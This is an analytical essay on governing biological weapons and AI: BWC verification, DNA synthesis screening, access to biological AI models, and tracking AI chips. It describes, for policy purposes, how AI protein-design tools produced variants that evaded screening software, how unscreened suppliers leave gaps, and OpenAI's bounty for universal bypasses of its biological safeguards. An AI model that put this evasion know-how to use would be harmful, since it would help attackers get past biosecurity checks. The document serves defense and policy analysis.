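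Some of the contrast between the treaties comes from science. A large chemical attack takes tonnes of material, and a factory that makes tonnes of nerve agent has to buy tonnes of ingredients, so inspectors can compare what a plant bought with what it made and sold. This kind of accounting doesn't work for living organisms because they multiply. Bacteria that double every hour increase about a millionfold in 20 hours, so inspectors who counted everything in a laboratory's freezers would still know little about what it could produce next week. Biological equipment is also harder to classify. Lewis recalls that earlier efforts to control biological weapons considered restrictions on breweries, since the vessels that ferment beer can also grow germs. Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly believe true verification of the BWC may be impossible for reasons like these.

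The remaining differences between the chemical and biological treaties are political. Nothing about microbes limits the biological treaty's support unit to four people or stops governments from declaring their laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union had huge chemical stockpiles in the 1980s, and each wanted to watch the other destroy its weapons. American chemical companies helped design the inspections and supported the treaty. Drug companies were much warier of the biological protocol because a sample of a production strain can give away a valuable product.

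Both treaties also cover toxins, the poisons that living things make, so the OPCW already inspects for a small part of what the BWC bans. FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* supports a plan for a network of laboratories that could identify such toxins after an attack.

Inspections have not made the chemical weapons ban secure. Syria violated it while a member, and the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in Britain and riot control agents in Ukraine. The British statement also credits the treaty with eliminating all declared stockpiles, and inspectors watched their destruction. The BWC could never offer anything comparable, because no member admits to having a stockpile.

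### The working group's last week

In 2022 the members of the BWC set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification back on the agenda for the first time in 21 years. They gave it 60 days of meetings over four years and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not. The annual Meeting of States Parties that December lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

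The group's draft report would create a scientific advisory body. A committee of up to 25 experts would write its reports, alongside a larger review group, and temporary groups could study particular subjects. Members have agreed that the experts should act in a personal capacity and that the body should report every year. The body is probably the most useful item in the package for a treaty that must keep up with AI, because members now meet to review the convention only every five years.

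The plan for verification is weaker. Members broadly agree that the next review conference should set up another working group, open to all of them, to discuss compliance and verification. The proposed "compliance mechanism" would therefore be a forum for designing one. Members also disagree about the group's terms of reference. CBW Events reports that some think only legally binding measures can work, while others would combine them with voluntary ones. The United States wanted the group to focus on Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy weapons, while many others wanted it to look at the whole treaty.

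Much of that argument is about Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. Poorer countries want better access to equipment and training, and a way to challenge governments that refuse to export to them, while exporters want to decide for themselves which sales are too risky. The draft therefore creates a second body, for cooperation and assistance, and negotiators have taken care to make the two bodies mirror each other.

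CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that members had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the text after the August session. Agreement is further off than that figure suggests, because acceptance of any paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and any member can block the report. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had set aside some of the hardest questions, including sanctions and whether the new bodies would need consensus to make decisions. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, although most other delegations supported the general direction. The United States also held out on several points and at one stage joined Iran in asking for more time.

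The tenth and last session runs from December 7 to 11, 2026, and the Meeting of States Parties from December 14 to 16. That meeting must set dates for the next review conference, due in 2027. Meyer wants the conference to be able to put decisions into effect at once, because some might otherwise wait until the following one in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie himself thinks the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, partly because it has no article on cooperation to bargain over.

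Governments have one way to investigate after an attack. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to examine alleged use of chemical or biological weapons under procedures that date from 1989. In October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries called for a review of those procedures, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The procedures are old enough to need a review, but it would also let governments that dislike such investigations try to restrict them. The procedures also cover only the use of weapons, so they can't help find a secret program before an attack.

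### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American resistance to verification. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

The promise soon became more modest. A month later, the United States (2025) referred in an official statement to "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. In December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, presented the initiative at a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

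Jean Pascal Zanders's blog The Trench gives a detailed account of the event. DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the system to that month's negotiations. When the August 2026 session opened, it had only one working paper, which was from Iran and was about attacks on medical and biological facilities.

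The Trump administration may also have lacked the staff to do the work. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing *The Washington Post*, reports that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Biden's term, but that under Trump it at times had no one working only on biosecurity.

Still, some of DiNanno's ideas are good. BWC members are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories, biodefense programs and unusual outbreaks, and many never do. A language model could help a small health ministry prepare its report. Other models could translate the reports and compare them with scientific papers, patents, purchases and satellite images. If a country declared no work on a dangerous pathogen but its scientists kept publishing on it, other members could at least ask why. Georgetown Security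 Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI could improve how members collect and compare information but cannot create a verification regime they have not agreed to.

Rare violations are a problem for any automated search. Suppose that 10 of the world's 10,000 relevant laboratories were secretly working on weapons, and that a very good AI system flagged 90% of the guilty laboratories and only 2% of the innocent ones. It would flag 9 guilty laboratories and about 200 innocent ones, so more than 95% of its accusations would be false. Inspectors could visit the flagged laboratories to identify the guilty ones, but the BWC has no inspectors. Competent cheaters would also keep their work off the internet, which would lower the real detection rate.

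AI might do more after an outbreak, when it could compare the pathogen's genome with known strains, look for signs of engineering, and work out from the pattern of cases where the disease started. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in this kind of attribution. But a commission report summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* warns that AI might also design agents that escape existing attribution methods.

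Better analysis alone would not have settled the Sverdlovsk case sooner. In the early 1990s the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues plotted where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military laboratory, which ruled out bad meat as the cause. A computer could do that analysis in seconds, but it took more than a decade because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records and foreigners could not interview the families. AI would have needed the same data, which a government can withhold if it is hiding something.

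Even a perfect reconstruction of the leak would only have shown where the spores came from. Legality under Article I depends on purpose, and a laboratory may legally keep anthrax to develop vaccines. AI can find evidence about purpose, such as orders for munitions or a research program far larger than any vaccine would need, but people have to decide whether an innocent explanation is believable. Governments would also ask who trained the model. Fluegel thinks that exporting American AI tools would keep Trump interested in the convention, and he may be right, but Russia and Iran are unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model's analysis.

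### Whether a separate AI ban would add anything

Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have jointly called for laws to prevent the use of AI to create biological weapons. Amodei's request to the Security Council would turn such laws into an agreement between governments.

An agreement that only banned governments from using AI to make biological weapons would repeat Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. It might have some value as a signal, especially if the United States and China signed it together. It could also do slight harm by implying that the convention didn't already cover weapons made with AI.

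Lewis thinks the calls for an agreement are "disconnected from reality". He argues that governments do not yet share a view of the danger and that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He also thinks AI changes little about biological weapons, which he considers easy to make but hard to use, since they can infect the attacker's own side. That risk gives most governments a good reason to avoid them, but it is much less likely to deter a small group that does not care whom it infects. A duty on developers would be meant to stop such groups.

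Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) forbids members to help other states get biological weapons, and Article IV requires them to prevent people from making such weapons on their territory. Neither specifies what a company must do if its model could teach someone abroad to make a biological weapon. A chatbot's answer is not a biological agent, and a developer that helps an attacker by accident has no hostile purpose. A new rule could require governments to make developers test their models for dangerous biological help before release, restrict access to any dangerous capabilities the tests reveal, and protect the trained parameters from theft. For open-weight models, developers would have to do all of this before publication.

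Governments could agree on this without a new treaty. Review conferences regularly record shared understandings of what the articles mean, which is how members settled in 1996 that the convention covers use. The 2027 conference could record that the duty to "prohibit and prevent" extends to AI developers. That would require consensus, and the United States has been questioning even references to legally binding measures. If the conference failed to agree, the few countries with frontier developers could adopt the same rule in their own laws, which would cover most of the models that matter.

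The hard part would again be deciding how much help from a model is too much. The general purpose criterion judges people by their purposes, but a model gives the same answer to a vaccine researcher and an attacker. A duty on developers would therefore need a list of capabilities to test for, which would soon be out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by keeping its lists of chemicals separate from its ban, so members could add the Novichok nerve agents to the lists in 2019, after the attack in Britain, without changing the ban.

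An AI rule could work the same way, with a permanent duty stated in general terms and a list of tests that experts revise as models improve. One of the BWC's proposed temporary groups could draft that list. It would need to publish only the kinds of help to test for, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment with a dangerous virus, not the questions themselves. National institutes could then write their own tests. The group could normally meet on 60 days' notice, which is fast for diplomacy, but AI companies sometimes release two models in that time.

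## Controlling access to DNA synthesis and biological AI models

A treaty among governments does little against a small group of attackers, which is not bound by it. Patrick and Barton (2024) point out in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* that such groups are also harder to deter than states. Japan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention for about a decade when the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. The treaty did not stop the attack, which failed because the cult had grown a harmless vaccine strain.

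Governments can still control what such a group needs. To engineer a virus, the group needs DNA, which it can order from a supplier or print on its own benchtop synthesis machine. It may also want advice from a chatbot or designs from a biological AI model. Developers train these models on data such as protein or DNA sequences. A small part of the data they need is sensitive, including measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread.

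DNA is the easiest of these to control because somebody has to manufacture it, whereas anyone can copy a published model or dataset. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes a search through more than 200 possible control points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, in which none looked as promising as synthetic DNA. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and a supplier can see who the customer is and what they want. Staff of Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds screening work, wrote the essay.

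Controls on DNA synthesis would not stop someone who already has a live pathogen. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist who already had access to the bacterium at an Army laboratory.

### How a supplier screens an order

Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a dangerous virus to develop a diagnostic test. The supplier's software compares the order with a database of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and finds a match. The supplier also checks the customer's identity, institution and publications, and looks for the name on sanctions lists. Because the sequence matched, a specialist asks what the gene is for. If the answer is convincing, the supplier ships the gene. If not, it refuses the order and keeps a record. Under the stricter rules, it also reports the order to the authorities, since the customer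 could otherwise try another supplier.

Human review is necessary because of false alarms. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, of which ten are dangerous, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. (The maker of one tool listed by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security claims a rate below 2%.) The software would flag

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

harmless orders. If it also caught nine of the ten dangerous ones, only about one flag in 1,100 would be real. A supplier that refused every flagged order would mostly be obstructing medical research. Now suppose that reviewers clear 99% of the harmless orders and stop all nine dangerous ones. Suppliers would still refuse about 100 harmless orders along with the nine, so a refusal is weak evidence that a customer meant harm.

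Reviewing flagged orders is affordable. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with AI's help. At the higher price, checking the customers behind 10,000 flagged orders would cost about $140,000, or 14 cents for each of the million orders. Checking every customer by hand would cost much more, at about $14 each, or a fifth of the price of a $70 gene.

DNA suppliers that screen orders can lose business to those that do not. Gammack, who heads a supplier that screens, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a competitor that skips it may win the order. This is why he and others in the industry want the government to regulate it.

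### Why coverage matters more than quality

If suppliers with 80% of the market screen, a buyer can still turn to the other 20%. Let c be the share of the market that screens, and d the share of dangerous orders that screening catches. A buyer who picks a supplier at random, in proportion to market share, gets a dangerous order through on the first attempt with probability

(1 − c) + c × (1 − d).

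| Market that screens | Dangerous orders caught when screened | Chance of getting through on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 28% |
| 80% | 99% | 21% |
| 95% | 90% | 14.5% |
| 95% | 99% | 6% |

Compared with the top row, nearly perfect software lowers the risk by only a quarter, while extending the existing software to 95% of the market halves it. These figures assume that the buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen orders. A buyer who can tell will order from one that doesn't, so improving the other suppliers' software will not reduce the risk.

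IFP argues that screening DNA orders still helps even if one supplier is careless. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. In IFP's model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefits grow quickly above 50 or 60%. IFP wants coverage to reach 80% by 2030.

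The analogy holds only if refused buyers face consequences, as car thieves did. With a 28% chance of success per attempt, a buyer who can try three times without being reported has a 63% chance of succeeding, and one who keeps trying will succeed eventually. If the police had an even chance of stopping him after each refusal, his chance of ever succeeding would be about 44%. Much of the protection that people usually credit to the software therefore depends on reporting.

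Actual coverage is well short of 80%. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization that promotes screening, found publicly identifiable screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, but some suppliers that do screen do it badly. When researchers placed test orders under false pretenses, many suppliers shipped material they should have questioned. According to IFP, experts debated the methods of one such study, but unpublished studies reached the same general conclusion.

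### Rules in force and under discussion

On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework under which suppliers had vouched for their own compliance. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must now buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will set the standards and test whether suppliers can be fooled. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count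 against a whole university.

The policy also covers benchtop machines. New machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with narrow exceptions for offline use. Machines already in laboratories are exempt, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), an account of reporting by *Science*. In the same article, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks its minimum length leaves room for evasion, and Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work.

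The largest gap is in sales to private buyers. A company or individual without federal funding can buy from any supplier, and a supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to screen. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could require screening across the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking for such a law. Executives of American DNA manufacturers, which the law would regulate, also signed.

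The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would, if passed, be the first binding law to cover every supplier selling into one market, according to SIPRI's *Combating new bioweapon risks* (2026), an interview with the researcher Miranda Smith. As of September, the European Parliament aimed to vote in December but still had thousands of proposed amendments to settle. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares the act with policy elsewhere and is the main source for the table.

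| Rule | Who has to screen | Status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 | Loss of funding for buyers |
| European Union | All suppliers to the EU market | Proposal, with adoption expected in 2027 | Up to 5% of a supplier's annual global revenue |
| New Zealand | All suppliers | Bill stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms | New offenses |
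| Britain | Nobody, though guidance asks all suppliers to | Guidance published October 2024 | None |
| China | Nobody | No national guidance | None |
| ISO 20688-2 | Suppliers that adopt the standard | Published 2024 | None |

Britain's guidance is fairly demanding for a voluntary measure. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and have customers update their details every 18 months. For some sequences, customers must prove that they can legally have the material. Under the standard from ISO, the international standards body, producers "should make use of a DNA sequence screening mechanism" (quoted in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*). Governments can write the standard into law but are not required to.

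China matters most among the places without a rule. IFP estimates that China has 33% of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA, compared with 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. If American and European laws each applied only at home, they would cover only about 36% of suppliers, well below the level at which IFP expects screening to work. Adding China would bring the figure to 69%. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already say they screen through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, so a Chinese mandate would require something they say they already do.

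US rules for selling DNA to American customers can influence foreign suppliers even without China's agreement. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and that rules for everyone selling to them could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. According to IFP, at least one German supplier adopted better screening because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants. But the second estimate assumes rules for the whole American market, and the November policy covers only the federally funded part. A Chinese supplier that sells only in Asia would also have no need to comply.

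### What AI does to screening

Most screening software looks for resemblance to a known threat, so a design that works the same way but looks different could get past it. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, which *Science* published in October 2025. They used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. One program missed more than three-quarters of them. After the software makers patched their programs, the programs caught an average of 97% of the versions the researchers thought most likely to keep working.

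The two rates are not directly comparable because the second leaves out designs that would probably have failed anyway. The study was also done entirely on computers, and nobody made the dangerous proteins. IFP reports that when researchers made a few harmless proteins altered in a similar way, these did not reliably keep their function. The study is good evidence that screening based on resemblance has a weakness and that companies can fix much of it quickly once they know about it, but it doesn't show that anyone could have made a weapon this way.

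In June, IFP argued that such evasion was not the most pressing problem, since an attacker does not need AI to find a supplier that never screens. By November, Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote the IFP piece, was more worried. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that better techniques for assembling DNA mean that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, and that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless developers improve them. They have promoted screening for years and still expect to fix these problems, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped.

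AI can also design entire viruses. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used Evo, a family of AI models trained on DNA, to write genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. According to IFP, some differed enough from any known phage to count as a new species.

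The experiment showed that a model can write a complete, working genome, but not that a model can design a virus that infects people. The team started from one of the best-studied phages in biology, whose genome has about 5,400 bases, while the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000. About 95% of the designs failed, and finding the ones that worked took a skilled laboratory. The team also needed physical DNA for every design, so a supplier could still have refused to make it. However, screening software has less to compare a design with when nothing closely related exists in nature.

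### Access to the models and their data

Developers of biological AI models can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But they released the model with open weights, and other researchers have since shown that further training can restore some of the missing ability. Withholding data works better when the data is hard to get elsewhere, which is true of some unpublished laboratory measurements but not of the genomes that scientists have published for decades.

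The alternative is managed access, under which developers decide who may use a model according to how dangerous it is. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, has proposed a framework that combines risk levels for models, tiers of access and checks on whether users are legitimate. A model that predicts the shapes of ordinary proteins might be free for anyone to download. Users of a more powerful design model might have to prove who they are and where they work. A model that could help make a virus more dangerous might stay on the developer's servers, where approved scientists could use it and the developer would log their use.

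Chatbot companies already use safeguards of this kind, blocking dangerous biological questions for most users and sometimes exempting those they trust. OpenAI pays outsiders up to $50,000 to find a universal way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), so it evidently accepts that they may have flaws. The filters also do not restrict the use of open-weight models, and access tiers for specialized models will matter less as general chatbots become able to do the same work.

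Many scientists dislike managed access because it slows research, including research on vaccines and drugs, and because a famous university can prove its legitimacy more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country. There is a precedent for their complaint. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, in May 2024, it limited outsiders to a website with restrictions on use. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest, partly because they could not check the published results. DeepMind released the code that November, and by then other groups were publishing open models with similar abilities. (Its reasons for the restrictions were mostly commercial, but a laboratory that cannot get access loses the same time either way.)

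Supporters can answer that only the few most dangerous models need the top tier. A shared credential would also make access fairer. IFP suggests that scientists could prove their legitimacy once and use that proof with every DNA supplier and AI company. A public body could issue the credential free to laboratories without compliance staff. This makes a narrow top tier defensible. Restrictions on ordinary protein design tools are much harder to justify, because they would burden thousands of scientists and, judging by AlphaFold 3, delay a determined user by only a few months.

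No government has settled who should run such a system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of biological AI models. Another American policy, from July 2026, restricts dangerous laboratory experiments but mostly leaves purely computational research alone. Governments have good reason to worry about overreach. O'Prey and Teran, in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe an exercise in which senior leaders faced a fictional pandemic that killed 60 million people and that an extremist group had engineered with AI. The findings still included a warning against undue constraints on science, along with a call for an official international forum on the problem.

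### What an international body could add

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* observes that no binding global screening standard exists, so the scrutiny an order gets can depend on where the customer places it. An international body could begin by settling which sequences suppliers must flag. Suppliers now use different databases, and a supplier that flags too much loses customers. Much of the groundwork exists. According to IFP, an industry and research consortium has classified more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. *Closing the implementation gap* describes a group led by IBBIS that is trying to harmonize screening standards.

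The body could also audit suppliers by placing test orders, especially in countries that have no equivalent of NIST. Publishing the results is sensible in aviation but would be a mistake here, because attackers could use a list of failed suppliers to decide where to order. Auditors could report failures privately to the supplier and its government, and publish only how well each country supervises its industry. The United States will have trouble keeping failures secret, since its grantees need to know which suppliers have certificates.

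Shared lists of refused orders would help suppliers identify customers who go from one supplier to the next. Each supplier sees only its own orders and may miss a pattern that would be obvious across several suppliers. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for legal protection for American suppliers that share such information. Sharing it across borders would be harder, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the United States and China already discourages this. A neutral body could hold the list in encrypted form, so that suppliers could check a name without seeing each other's customers. In the example above, perhaps 100 of every 109 refused orders would be harmless, so a listing should lead only to a closer look, and customers would need a way to clear their names.

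Poorer countries mostly need help, rather than pressure, to screen DNA orders. IBBIS interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by their suppliers, largely because few of those countries have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues warn that if richer countries insist on the most advanced screening methods from the start, small suppliers may give up altogether. They propose starting with a basic sequence check, a simple identity check and good records. IBBIS offers free screening software. It is based in Switzerland partly to avoid being seen as part of any one government.

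Security Council Resolution 1540 already provides a legal basis for all this, because it requires every UN member to outlaw biological weapons in private hands. The Council adopted it unanimously in 2004, after investigators exposed a private network that sold nuclear technology. The resolution also covers nuclear and chemical weapons. It forbids governments to help private groups get any of the three and requires effective controls over related materials, including at borders. It defines those materials to include equipment and technology, so it is reasonable to read it as covering synthesis machines and possibly some biological AI models. But it does not mention DNA orders, which were a small business in 2004, and each government decides for itself which controls count as effective.

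The Council could state that effective controls on biological materials include DNA screening. That would turn a voluntary practice into a duty for 193 countries without a new treaty, although any permanent member could veto it. The committee that oversees the resolution could instead recommend screening as good practice, which would have less force but might be easier to agree on. The committee is due to complete a full review of the resolution by the end of 2027. It collects national reports and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it, but it cannot punish anyone and has only about nine experts. Another body would have to test suppliers. IBBIS is the obvious candidate because it has the software and the standards group, although it has no legal authority.

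## Counting and locating AI chips

Most plans to limit self-improvement start with AI chips because developers cannot do without them and somebody has to manufacture them. Synthetic DNA plays much the same role for engineered viruses, but chips are easier to control. A frontier model takes thousands of chips, each costing tens of thousands of dollars, whereas a dangerous gene fits in a small tube. Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 paper in which Girish Sastry and others call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, suppliers can withhold it and inspectors can count it.

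So far, outsiders can only estimate how many chips each country has. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that chips with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used chip from 2022) were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power.

### From the factory to the data center

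TSMC usually prints the processor for an Nvidia chip in Taiwan, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. One silicon wafer holds about 60 H100-sized processors, some of which fail, so wafer records can be used to calculate the maximum number of chips. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm joins the memory to the processor. Packaging is the best stage to start a registry because few firms do it and it is the first step that produces a working AI chip, which the maker can give a serial number and a secret digital key.

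After that, the chip gets harder to track. A server manufacturer typically puts eight chips in one machine. Distributors sell the machines to companies that may install them in somebody else's building and rent out the computing power. Each sale or move is a point at which the chip's location can be recorded or lost.

The US government already imposes checks on chip manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to treat an advanced processor as a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packager vouches that it isn't one. A few months earlier, processors that TSMC had made for another customer were found in chips from the Chinese technology company Huawei.

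Importing countries' records can be poor. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on December 1, 2026, that "we do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of buyers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the customs figures don't show who has them now.

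### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The IAEA has decades of experience in keeping track of a dangerous material, which makes its safeguards the obvious model for a chip registry. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. The operator of each facility keeps accounts, and inspectors check them against what they find, using a simple sum:

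material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A result above zero may mean that someone has taken material, but it is usually due to measurement error. A large plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. If it measured the plutonium to within 1%, 80 kilograms could appear to be missing even if none had been stolen.

Inspectors judge such gaps against the "significant quantity", which is roughly what a country would need for one bomb, allowing for waste. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The plant's possible error is therefore enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also use other methods there. The significant quantity also helps determine how often they visit. If a country diverts that much plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a form that is nearly usable in a weapon, the IAEA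 aims to find out within about a month. Between visits, cameras record the storage areas and seals show whether anybody has opened a container.

Iraq exposed the weakness of this system. Inspectors visited its main nuclear center, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. They missed a large secret program to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Iraq did some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not enter. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. That June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

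The inspectors had counted correctly, but only what Iraq declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for what a country has not declared. Countries that accept it must also declare their uranium mines and the factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit other places, generally with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect traces of uranium. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 countries have accepted it, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

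A chip registry that covered only declared data centers would miss chips held elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would therefore also search for undeclared chips, using sales records, power monitoring, intelligence, challenge inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Whistleblower tips may be the cheapest of these methods. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a bill that passed the Senate would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines resulting from their information.

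### Where chips differ from uranium

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian value | Power and medicine, but highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses | The same chips serve ordinary customers and train frontier models |
| Where it is | More than 1,000 sites under IAEA safeguards | Five US companies own about 71% of computing power, and many smaller owners have the rest |
| Useful life | Thousands to millions of years | Probably three to six years |
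| Ease of hiding | A bomb's worth fits in a bag, but handling it leaves traces | A few chips fit in a bag, but thousands need a lot of power and cooling |
| Dangerous quantity | Fixed by physics and agreed | Changes with algorithms, and nobody has agreed on one |

The ownership figure in the table comes from Epoch AI and is for the end of 2025. By then, the share held by the five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had risen to 71%, from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google alone about a quarter of the world's total. This concentration helps inspectors because a handful of owners could account for most chips, but the few thousand chips that matter most would probably be in the remaining 29%.

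Chips are easier to count than uranium because they are separate objects, so counting them doesn't involve the kind of measurement error found at the plutonium plant. Inspectors do have to record each chip's model as well as the number of chips, because newer models are faster. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that their total computing power doubled.

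Unlike plutonium, AI chips smuggled today will be scrap within a decade. But short lifetimes also make chips harder to track. If the world had a constant 15 million chips that lasted three to six years, owners would discard between 2.5 and 5 million a year, and a dishonest owner could report working chips as scrap. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed, or at least take away a part that each chip needs to work.

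### The size of a hidden project

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed each one achieves in practice, times how long they run:

C = N × s × t.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers usually use for training, but the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a realistic speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. A secret project with 10,000 H100s would therefore perform

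10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Each chip is rated at 700 watts. The servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so the project would draw about 14 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 16 times as much computation as the project would use. The table also includes the 10²⁴ FLOP limit from the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. Its chip costs are based on the 2025 figure of about $31,000 each.

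| Training run completed in 90 days | H100s | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (draft treaty limit) | 320 | 0.45 MW | $10 million |
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 14 MW | $310 million |
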